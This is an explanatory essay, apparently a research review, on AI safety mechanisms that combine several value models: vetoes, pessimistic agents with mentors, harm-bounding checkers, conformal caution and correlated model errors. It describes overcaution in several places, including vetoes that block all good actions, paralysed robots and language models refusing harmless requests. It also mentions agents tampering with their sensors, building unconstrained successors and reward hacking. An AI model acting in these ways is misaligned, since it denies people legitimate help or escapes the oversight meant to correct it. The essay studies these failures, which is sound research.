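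Having several models doesn't avoid the theorem. If each plan's outcome is certain and each model vetoes whatever it scores below a fixed floor, the vetoes and the average together amount to one reward function that gives the lowest score to anything a model vetoes, and the theorem applies to that function. This is consistent with the veto guarantee, because a model within a small *e* of the truth everywhere would already contain the required information.

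Marklund and colleagues also prove Goldilocks' Law, which states that, under a mild condition, an agent can do better than an uninformed policy even if its objective contains very little information, as long as a penalty keeps the agent close enough to such policies. A veto instead rules out some results but doesn't limit how hard the agent searches among the rest, so it relies more on the models being right.

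The condition on the default fails if the default is already a disaster. In that case, the guarantee is only that the agent won't make things much worse.

### An agent that expects the worst of anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a safe mentor as their default and try to prevent disasters that no designer has described. Their agent holds many world-models, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. At every step it does the following:

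1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, until together they cover more than a share *β* of its beliefs.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models.
3. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do. If this beats its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan's worst case is zero.

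The proofs assume that the true world-model and the mentor's real policy are among the candidates. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened and that a program could recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause *E* is at least

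$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where *w(μ)* is the prior weight of the true world-model *μ*. The constant *c_E* comes from the proof, which gives *μ* a pessimistic twin. The twin makes the same predictions as *μ* until *E* happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the twin's weight stays at *c_E* times the weight of *μ*. The weight of *μ* is unlikely to fall far, because it is true. If *β* is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent consults. Any plan that would cause *E* then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or lets the mentor decide.

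In effect, the twin has a veto. Unlike the model in the veto guarantee, the twin is false, and it protects the agent only because it is pessimistic and nothing has refuted it yet. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model within the limits on time and memory, so every such event has a twin.

The guarantee requires the agent to be extremely cautious. The denominator in the formula is the twin's prior weight. If that is one in 100,000, a 99 percent guarantee needs a *β* of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, since the true model and its twin would both gain weight. The agent is also impractical to build unless the set of world-models is very simple.

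The theorem protects only against the agent taking the last step towards a disaster. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the agent learns to favour heads. Eventually an observer becomes 99 percent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made them all. If this event is simple enough for the theorem to cover, a very cautious agent will almost never trigger it. The event still happens, so the choice that finally convinces the observer must nearly always be the mentor's, after a long run of the agent's choices. Similarly, an agent's earlier actions could leave a real mentor in a situation where every available action ends badly.

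### Limits on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same kind of caution to a system that checks another agent's actions. They imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. Suppose nine members put the chance of harm from an action at 1 percent, and the tenth puts it at 90 percent. The average is 9.9 percent, so a rule that rejects actions above 10 percent would allow this one, even though the chance of harm is 90 percent if the tenth member is right. The rule would reject the action if it used the highest estimate instead of the average.

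Some members are less credible than others, so the checker has to decide which ones to ignore. Bengio and colleagues prove two main results, both of which require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The checker uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and another theory can then have a higher product only by predicting more harm. The result doesn't give the amount of data required.

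An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations usually aren't independent. In this case, the checker goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least *α* times the total probability of the theories so far, including itself. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true chance of harm at every time and for every action.

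Bengio and colleagues tested the checkers on an exploding slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay a point. The payout also includes random noise. If it exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 possible lists, which it considers equally likely, and gets up to 25 turns. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each checker, at several limits on the chance of an explosion per turn.

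Caution had no clear advantage. With *α* close to 0, the checker rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a checker that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. Even a checker that knew the true list allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per turn, since 25 turns at that risk end in an explosion about 93 percent of the time.

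A 95 percent guarantee of never underestimating the danger would have required an *α* below about 0.00005, because the true list has a prior probability of 1/1,024. In practice, the checker underestimated the danger much less often than the theory allows. But when *α* was large, it usually underestimated the danger of the arms with a 50 percent chance of exploding, which matter most.

The cautious approach has a clearer advantage when evidence can't show which theory of harm is right. Suppose one theory is about actual harm and another is about the harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work, both theories predict the same data, so an agent could learn for years without being able to tell them apart. With a small enough *α*, the checker will most likely keep both. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the first theory, the checker can block the agent's first attempt to do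 it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures harm relative to a default, as the veto rule does. Its guardrail withholds an AI's answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too much compared with not answering. (Going from a 1 percent to a 2 percent chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7.) A separate limit covers the increase over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that exceeds this limit despite the guardrail. The guardrail's threshold works like a tolerance for each action, and the deployment limit works like a budget for the total. People have to choose the overall limit because it is a moral decision.

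### Golden handcuffs

An agent can also get this kind of protection by maximising expected reward, without looking at worst cases. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent regularly gets good rewards, trying something new could raise its reward only a little but, as far as it knows, might lower it to −*L*.

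If the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that it will get −*L* from now on, its expected value is at most

$$(1-q) - qL = 1 - (L+1)\,q$$

A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, so the mentor always takes over if *q* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 1,999, a *q* of one in a thousand is enough. The agent's prior includes every environment that a program can simulate, and shorter programs get more weight. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, some fairly short program predicts endless losses once it happens.

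Let *K(E)* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event *E*. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes *E* before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

for some constant *C*. The guarantee no longer depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment, as Cohen and Hutter's did. The agent also learns to match or outdo its best mentor almost all of the time. To do this, it sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while, with a probability that falls to 1 percent by the millionth step.

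Every extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required *L*, and the limit on how many times the agent calls in a mentor over safety concerns grows in proportion to *L*. Suppose *L* is 1,999, the agent discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, and its prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.01. The limit on the expected number of these calls is then about 920,000. The total stays finite however long the agent runs, but it could still be a heavy workload for the mentor.

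This result partly supports the expected-value view, since an average can be as cautious as a veto if the possible losses are large enough compared with the possible gains. In the river basin, the possible losses are too small compared with the possible gains for this to happen.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several weaknesses. No computer could run the agent exactly. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never achieve anything beyond its mentors' abilities. The mentors have to be safe even in situations the agent has created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it.

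### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The slot-machine experiment doesn't show whether caution prevents disasters when every model is somewhat wrong, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates. With little extra work, researchers could rerun the experiment without the true list. They could also remove every list that differs from it in fewer than, say, three features. Repeating this with other cutoffs would show how quickly each checker's protection weakens as the best remaining model gets worse.

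A more realistic test would use learned reward models in a simulated world where the experimenters know the true values and have planted some catastrophic actions. They would test every rule with the same models and planner, so that only the method of combining the scores differed. They would then increase the number of candidate actions the planner searches from a handful to many thousands, since a larger search is more likely to find an action that all the models overrate.

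Experimenters would have to compare the rules at equal usefulness. Any rule can avoid catastrophes by refusing to act, so they should first tune each one to give the same average gain on ordinary tasks. They should also give the expected-value rule a fair chance to be cautious by setting larger penalties for severe losses. They would also need enough trials. Even if a rule causes no catastrophes in 3,000 attempts, they can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about one in a thousand.

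If the veto rule still caused far fewer catastrophes than the average as the search grew stronger, that would be good evidence for building it into real systems. If the two catastrophe rates rose together, developers would do better to work on more accurate models.

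## Does caution end in paralysis?

In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She divides her confidence among four moral theories. Three are forms of utilitarianism, which permit only the option that produces the most welfare. One counts only the welfare of humans, another counts that of all vertebrates, and the third counts that of all animals. The fourth theory forbids eating pork.

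| Meal | Human welfare (0.4) | Vertebrate welfare (0.3) | Animal welfare (0.1) | No pork (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Lentil curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

At least two theories forbid each meal, so if every theory can veto whatever it forbids, Kira can't order anything. She can't go hungry either, because all three forms of utilitarianism rank that below the curry and so forbid it.

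### Forbidden, or just worse than the default

A veto on forbidden options fails easily because some theories forbid everything except their best option. Two such theories with different best options are enough to exclude every option. In the river-basin table, the diversion is best on three value models and the canal repairs are best on the fourth. If each model permitted only its best action, the veto would exclude all five actions, including doing nothing.

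The two-step rule avoids this by testing only whether an option is worse than the default. Suppose Kira's default is to skip dinner. The curry is better than skipping dinner on the three utilitarian theories and no worse on the fourth, so it passes. The other two meals fail if the harm to pigs and clams outweighs her enjoyment. But if she has already ordered the pork pie and treats it as her default, the human-welfare theory vetoes both alternatives because she would enjoy them less. She then eats the pork pie, even though three of her four theories forbid it.

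Newberry and Ord expect a moral parliament to choose the curry, which nobody strongly opposes. Sixty of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, and ten strongly oppose the linguine. Newberry and Ord admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail for a firm verdict, and the curry may be less likely to win than they suggest. The 40 human-welfare delegates like it least, so they have no reason to switch to it unless the others offer them votes on some other decision. If nobody trades and the 20 no-pork delegates vote for the curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes, against 30 for each of the other meals.

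### Sunstein's argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that caution leads to paralysis. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he examines the precautionary principle, which many environmental laws and treaties rely on. Its strong version requires regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.

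Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this principle forbids the regulation as well, and so "leads in no direction at all". Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from badly tested medicines, but it also keeps them from medicines that could have saved their lives. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Even spending money can be dangerous, since richer people tend to be healthier. A proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than 200 million dollars a year, and might have saved as few as six lives a year. By the most pessimistic estimate that Sunstein cites, every 7 million dollars of regulatory costs leads to one death, so the limit could have killed nearly 30 people a year. He doesn't endorse the estimate, but the strong principle doesn't require good evidence of harm.

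Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They care more about what a change might cost them than about what they lose by staying put, and they often assume that nature is harmless. A zero-tolerance veto avoids Sunstein's contradiction by building a similar bias into an agent. It counts every loss relative to the default and ignores the benefits that the default gives up. If the river-basin agent ruled out any action that gave up more than 50 points of benefit on some model, it would rule out every action, because each one falls at least 70 points short of the best available score on at least one model.

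Defenders of precaution reply by limiting when it applies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
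- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

In the river basin, these conditions might justify rejecting the diversion if nobody trusted the models' weights. Maximin also chooses the canals over the city upgrade, and the conditions don't justify that choice, because the city upgrade's lowest score of 0.5 is hardly unacceptable and people would care about a gain of 50 points on welfare. Not everybody accepts the conditions as a general account of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures precaution, and that a collection of safety practices from navigation fits people's intuitions better.

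The demand for realistic threats is less controversial, and Hopster observes that scholars of the principle seem to agree on it. Hopster also lists the philosopher Daniel Steel among those who defend the principle's coherence. Steel replies to Sunstein with a consistency requirement, under which a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it also forbids. If a very low standard of evidence rules out both approving a drug and delaying it, regulators should raise the standard, or consider only more serious harms, until at least one option passes.

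Developers could apply the same test to a veto rule by judging the default by the same standard as the other proposals. If nothing passes, the standard is too strict. However, loosening it until some option passes may let a real hazard through.

### What should happen by default?

AI researchers have studied this choice while trying to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. A common method penalises the agent for changing the world relative to a baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) compares two ways of defining that baseline.

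One baseline for measuring change is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to undo that change.

The other baseline is the world as it would be if the agent stopped acting now. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can also remove the reason to clean up. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized at once if the open door would later let the wind knock something over. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

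A veto rule handles the vase better because it excludes only changes for the worse. An agent that has rescued the vase therefore gains nothing by putting it back.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent takes over a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. A better default is to keep to the lane, or to slow down and pull over. Experts may be able to design such a fallback, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Letting the present course continue works while that course is safe, but not if the river is already running through the diversion when the agent takes over.

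An AI could also try to keep as many options open as possible. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna says on the podcast AXRP that this can make an agent meddle. When somebody eats a sandwich, nobody can do anything else with it, so an agent rewarded for preserving options has a reason to take the sandwich away. Her own method compares the options that remain after the agent acts with those that would remain if it did nothing. The person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it alone. But this method again requires a definition of doing nothing, which Krakovna considers unclear outside simple test environments.

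The agent could also ask a human. This is often the best default when there is time, but the agent still needs something safe to do while it waits, and in case no answer comes.

Better prediction can make paralysis worse. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, and Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a very accurate simulator will foresee more of these differences. If it is penalized for all of them, it may never move. Value models help because a different pattern of rain matters only if some model scores it as worse. Krakovna doubts that a useful measure of side effects can ignore what people value.

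Stuart Armstrong suggests that an agent could learn what people value from what normally happens around it. People usually eat the sushi they order and seldom put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, he expects the first version of such an agent to be "far too conservative". A brilliant robot surgeon, for example, might hurt its patients so that they had the usual amount of pain after an operation. He plans to make the agent too cautious first and then remove as much of the caution as possible without bringing back the side effects.

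### When doing nothing is the disaster

Suppose heavy rain is about to send the river over an old dam and into a town. The agent can do nothing, or it can open a spillway that floods some farmland. The nature model rates doing nothing slightly higher, because the larger flood would replenish the wetlands downstream.

| Action | Welfare (0.4) | Fairness (0.3) | Rights (0.2) | Nature (0.1) | Weighted average |
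|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | −600 | −500 | −400 | 5 | −469.5 |
| Open the spillway | −10 | −20 | −10 | 2 | −11.8 |

If doing nothing is the default and no loss is tolerated, the veto rule blocks opening the spillway because the nature model scores it 3 points below the default, and the town floods. Bargaining from the same default fails for the same reason. Maximin opens the spillway because its worst score is −20, compared with −600 for doing nothing. The expected-value rule opens it too. A fixed floor of −50 also works, because it applies even to the default and so leaves the spillway as the only permitted action.

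A combination of rules can waste valuable time, just as a single veto can. In *The Irrational Machine* (2025), Howard describes how a robot can keep planning without ever taking a step. One safety rule keeps it out of slightly risky squares, a timer penalises detours, and an energy manager discourages it from starting to move. Each time the robot recalculates, waiting a moment longer looks slightly better than moving. Howard's remedies include committing to a plan for a short period and requiring a minimum advantage before switching to another. An agent should also count the expected harm from waiting, since a delay that is harmless once may do harm if repeated a thousand times.

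### Raising the tolerance in steps

The simplest remedy for a veto that blocks too much is to loosen it gradually:

1. The agent applies the veto at zero tolerance and takes the best action that passes.
2. If only the default passes, it raises the tolerance by a small amount and tries again.
3. If it reaches a maximum that its developers have set, it stops and asks for help or stays with the default.
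4. It subtracts any loss it accepts from its budget for total losses.

This would work in the flood example, where a tolerance of 3 is enough to allow the agent to open the spillway. With the same tolerance, an agent whose default is to keep repairing the canals can switch to the city upgrade.

Raising the tolerance doesn't help if the default is the diversion. The dam is the first alternative to pass, and only once the tolerance reaches 70 points. Even then the agent keeps diverting the river, because the diversion has a higher weighted average than the dam (26 versus 19.8). So a higher tolerance can prevent a veto over a trivial loss, but a bad default requires a floor or a different default.

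### Asking when the models disagree

An agent that asks about every disagreement will soon exhaust the people who have to answer. They may start approving everything, and then the veto no longer protects anyone. The agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble.

Suppose the nature model has vetoed the diversion and the agent can safely upgrade the city's supply instead. If the weighted average is a fair measure of value, permission to divert the river would add 26 − 20.55 = 5.45 points. With an even chance of approval, asking is worth about 2.7 points, and the agent should ask only if the delay and the use of the human's time would subtract less than that. The agent limited to the canals would gain 16.65 points from permission to upgrade the city's supply, so it has a stronger reason to ask.

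The AI can also ask about general rules instead of single cases. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent asks which features of its environment it may change, and chooses the most informative questions. In the river basin, the answer to "May I reduce wetland by up to 1 percent?" could settle hundreds of later decisions. The designs that let a mentor take over guarantee that requests for help eventually become rare, but only under strong assumptions.

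The person answering needs to know which model rates the plan badly and why. "Three models rate this plan highly, but it would kill most of the river's fish" is much more useful than a request to approve a plan with a score of 26.

### Looking for another option

Sometimes the agent is stuck only because its list of options is too short. Kira's problem might disappear if the restaurant had a mushroom pie she liked as much as the pork one. For this reason, Newberry and Ord let their delegates propose new options.

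An agent can search for them systematically. It starts with the best plan that a veto has blocked, finds which model triggered the veto, and looks for a change to the plan that would lift it. The river-basin agent stuck with the canals could start with the dam, which only the nature model ranks below its default. If it adds the wetland restoration described earlier, the combined project scores higher than the canals on all four models. The agent can switch to it at zero tolerance, which raises the weighted average from 3.9 to 20.1.

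This is the most attractive remedy, because the resulting plan isn't a loss under any model. But the longer the agent searches, the more it depends on the models being right. The added benefit also has to be real, since raising the dam without building the wetland would leave the loss uncompensated.

### Adjusting caution from experience

Developers can let the agent adjust its level of caution as results come in, instead of fixing it in advance. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which is named after conformal prediction, a statistical technique for making predictions with a guaranteed error rate.

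Let *λ* be the agent's level of caution, with higher values meaning more caution. After each action the agent observes a loss *ℓ* between 0 and 1. The developers choose the average loss they will accept, *α*, and a step size, *η*. The agent then updates its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a full loss raises caution by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. Undoing one full loss therefore takes 19 safe actions.

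The guarantee requires a level of caution, *λ*<sub>safe</sub>, at which the agent stops causing losses. In the simplest case it stops at once. The average loss over the first *n* actions is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where *λ*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, which must not be more than one step above *λ*<sub>safe</sub>. The proof adds up the updates. If the average loss were far above *α*, caution would have risen a long way. But it can't rise more than one step past the safe level, because the agent then causes no more losses and its caution starts to fall. This holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary chooses them.

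The bound can take many actions to become useful. With the numbers above, if caution starts at 0 and the safe level is 1, the bound limits the average loss to 16 percent after 100 actions and about 6 percent after 1,000.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this to an agent with several overseers, each of which scores its possible actions. They subtract a penalty from the agent's own score, *U*, for every difference between an overseer's score for the action, *q*(*a*), and its score for the default, *q*(*d*):

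$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(d)|$$

In the river basin, let *U* be the weighted average and the four value models be the overseers. With no caution, the agent diverts the river. It switches to the city upgrade once *λ* passes about 0.008 and stops acting altogether at about 0.39. It stops because the penalty counts gains as well as losses. A 50-point gain in welfare counts against the city upgrade as much as a 50-point loss would.

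Counting only losses would fix that, because no model scores the city upgrade below doing nothing, so its penalty would be zero. But it would break the guarantee. Overman and Bayati's proof requires every action except the default to have some penalty, so that enough caution always brings the agent back to the default. If only losses counted, an action that every overseer wrongly approved of would never be penalized, however much harm it had done.

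The guarantee also assumes that the default is safe. In the flood, doing nothing causes the loss, and under this update rule each loss makes the agent more cautious and so even more likely to do nothing. A limit on the average loss also does little against rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. An average loss of 5 percent may be acceptable for rude remarks but not for burst dams, and this agent becomes more careful only after something has gone wrong.

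Other methods set the level of caution before the agent acts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how much more likely a new policy can be than a trusted old one to take an action, and uses past data to set that limit for a chosen level of risk. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues guide aircraft along taxiways with a system that can't determine their exact position. The system forms a set of estimates that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and allows an action only if it is permissible under every estimate. Each estimate can therefore veto an action, and choosing a higher probability makes the veto stricter because it requires a larger set.

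*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani et al., 2025) shows that choosing the action with the best worst case over such a set is optimal for a risk-averse decision-maker. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the paper's method was more useful than existing ones and still avoided critical errors.

Moral theories are harder to calibrate because nobody can check whether the nature model was right about the value of a river, whereas an engineer can check later where an aircraft was. These methods therefore suit models that predict something people can observe, such as whether users will complain or fish will die.

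### What caution has cost in experiments

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy university campus, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but hit someone. The most cautious robot never arrived because it got stuck far from the crowd. With a large enough step size, the robot that adjusted its caution crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With a smaller step size, it took 20 seconds and still had a collision because it reacted too slowly.

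They also tested an older method that draws a safety zone around every pedestrian's predicted position and enlarges the zones after each wrong prediction. With this method, the robot took about 25 to 27 seconds and still had collisions. One reason is that the zones sometimes left it no path, so it stood still and pedestrians walked into it. This is only one scene, but it shows that too much caution can cause collisions.

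Overman and Bayati measured the cost in text adventure games, where each choice can earn points and may involve harm, deception or theft. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 model rated the actions, and five smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models acted as overseers for different ethical concerns. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that number counted. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

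| Rule | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Complete caution reduced the reward by about a third. But the agent could eliminate roughly 40 percent of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, perhaps because ethical choices in this game often lead to good results anyway. The rewards varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

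Caution hurt performance much more in *UBP2* (2026), in which Nabail, Cheng and colleagues train simulated robot arms. Each robot has several learned models of its reward, its environment and the long-run value of its actions. During training, it earns a bonus for trying actions on which the models disagree, since it can learn the most from those actions. In one experiment, the researchers turned this bonus into a penalty when they tested the robot.

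| Task | Success, ordinary test | Success, uncertainty penalised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |
| Sweep an object into a target | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Open a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |

The standard errors are large, up to about 24 percentage points, but the drops in the first three tasks are hard to dismiss. Nabail and colleagues suspect that disagreement between their models indicates where there is something to learn but is a poor guide to danger. If so, the robots gave up useful actions without avoiding much harm. The comparison also put the cautious robots at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the penalty was applied to a planner while the ordinary test used a trained policy. The researchers measured only success, so the experiment can't show whether the cautious robots broke fewer things.

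### How to measure the cost of a veto

Developers could estimate how much good is lost to caution by taking a random sample of the actions that their system vetoed, trying them in a simulator or having experts examine them, and estimating how many were acceptable and how much good they would have done. If the system vetoes 10 percent of the actions it considers best, a fifth of those vetoes are mistaken, and each mistake lowers the value of the outcome by 10 points, then mistaken vetoes lower it by an average of 0.2 points per decision. With a sample of 400 vetoes, developers could estimate the share of mistakes to within about 4 percentage points.

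For a language model, the equivalent is to count how often it refuses harmless requests. Developers should do this at several levels of caution and report it alongside the number of harmful requests that the model fulfils, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. They should also include urgent cases, such as a question about a child who has just swallowed bleach, because a test in which refusals never hurt anybody will make caution look less harmful than it is.

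The remedy also depends on where the losses come from. If most come from vetoes of options that a model rates as only slightly bad, a small tolerance will recover most of the lost value. But if they come from models that wrongly rate options as very bad, a tolerance high enough to prevent those vetoes would also let real disasters through, so the developers need better models.

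## What happens as more value models are added?

Suppose the river-basin agent's developers add a fifth value model, for heritage. It scores the canal repairs and the city upgrade at −1, because both involve digging near old buildings, and everything else at 0. At zero tolerance, the heritage model excludes those two projects and the nature model already excludes the dam and the diversion, so the agent can only do nothing. The weighted average hardly changes. If the heritage model has a weight of 0.05 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the city upgrade's average falls from 20.55 to about 19.5.

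A tolerance of 1 would lift this veto, but the next model might rate the action even lower. Under a veto rule, a new model can remove actions from the permitted list but can't add any. Adding models therefore blocks more catastrophic actions, but also more good ones. How quickly each number rises depends on how often the models make mistakes and how often they make the same ones.

### False vetoes and missed catastrophes

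A *false veto* is a veto on an action that is acceptable under the true values. If each model independently vetoes 5 percent of acceptable actions, an acceptable action passes all *n* models with probability 0.95ⁿ. A *missed catastrophe* is a catastrophic action that a model fails to veto. If each model independently misses 20 percent of catastrophic actions, all *n* models miss a given one with probability 0.2ⁿ.

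Models can also make a *shared error*, for instance because their developers trained them on the same data. If a share *q* of catastrophes fools every model at once, and each model independently misses a share *m* of the rest, the chance that a catastrophe passes is

$$q + (1-q)\,m^n$$

This never falls below *q*, however large *n* is.

| Models | Acceptable action blocked | Catastrophe passes, independent errors | Catastrophe passes, 5% shared error |
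|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.032% | 5.03% |
| 20 | 64% | Almost 0 | 5.00% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 0 | 5.00% |

With a shared error of 5 percent, going from five models to 20 prevents about three more catastrophes in 10,000 and blocks another 41 percent of acceptable actions.

These figures are for a single action, and an agent with many good options can still act if some are vetoed. If it has ten acceptable actions and the false vetoes are independent, 20 models block all ten only about 1 percent of the time, but 100 models do so 94 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic here too, because a model that vetoes all construction would block all ten actions if they were all building projects.

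Adding more vetoes doesn't guarantee a safer choice. If the new model vetoes the best safe plan, the agent chooses the permitted plan with the next-highest average score, which could be a catastrophic plan that no model vetoes.

### How often real models fail together

Nobody has measured the shared error of value models for catastrophic actions, but researchers have measured it for language models on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

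To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the first five provided 90 percent of that. An unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was no better than the best single judge on this dataset (72.0 against 71.8 percent) and worse on two others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

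Adding models doesn't necessarily help, even when they come from many companies. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. With so few cases, the true rate of shared failure could be from about 3 to 8 percent. Chen also estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a standard statistical model, and got only 2.3 percent.

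He proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. Their errors could be arranged so that either none or exactly two are wrong, and the three never all fail together. Alternatively, either one or all three could be wrong, with all three failing together a quarter of the time. In both arrangements, the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. Developers who want to know how often a catastrophe would pass every model therefore have to count the joint failures directly.

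The 5 percent figures don't carry over from hard mathematics problems to hidden catastrophes. The evidence still makes independent errors a poor assumption, so a developer who multiplies error rates together will probably be far too confident.

### What a larger search does

The arithmetic so far assumes the agent considers only one catastrophic action. Suppose it considers 10,000. If five independent models each miss 20 percent of them, about three will pass all five. Each further independent model cuts that number to a fifth, so with ten models there is about a one in a thousand chance that any pass. But if all the models share an error that makes them miss the same 5 percent, about 500 pass however many models are added. The agent then picks the permitted action with the highest average value, and an error that hides a disaster may also make the disastrous action look attractive.

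Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect of search when an agent averages the models' scores. Suppose the agent takes the highest-scoring of *K* candidates, and *v* bounds the spread of the error in the average score, much as a variance does. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chosen candidate's average score exceeds its true value by an expected amount of at most

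$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

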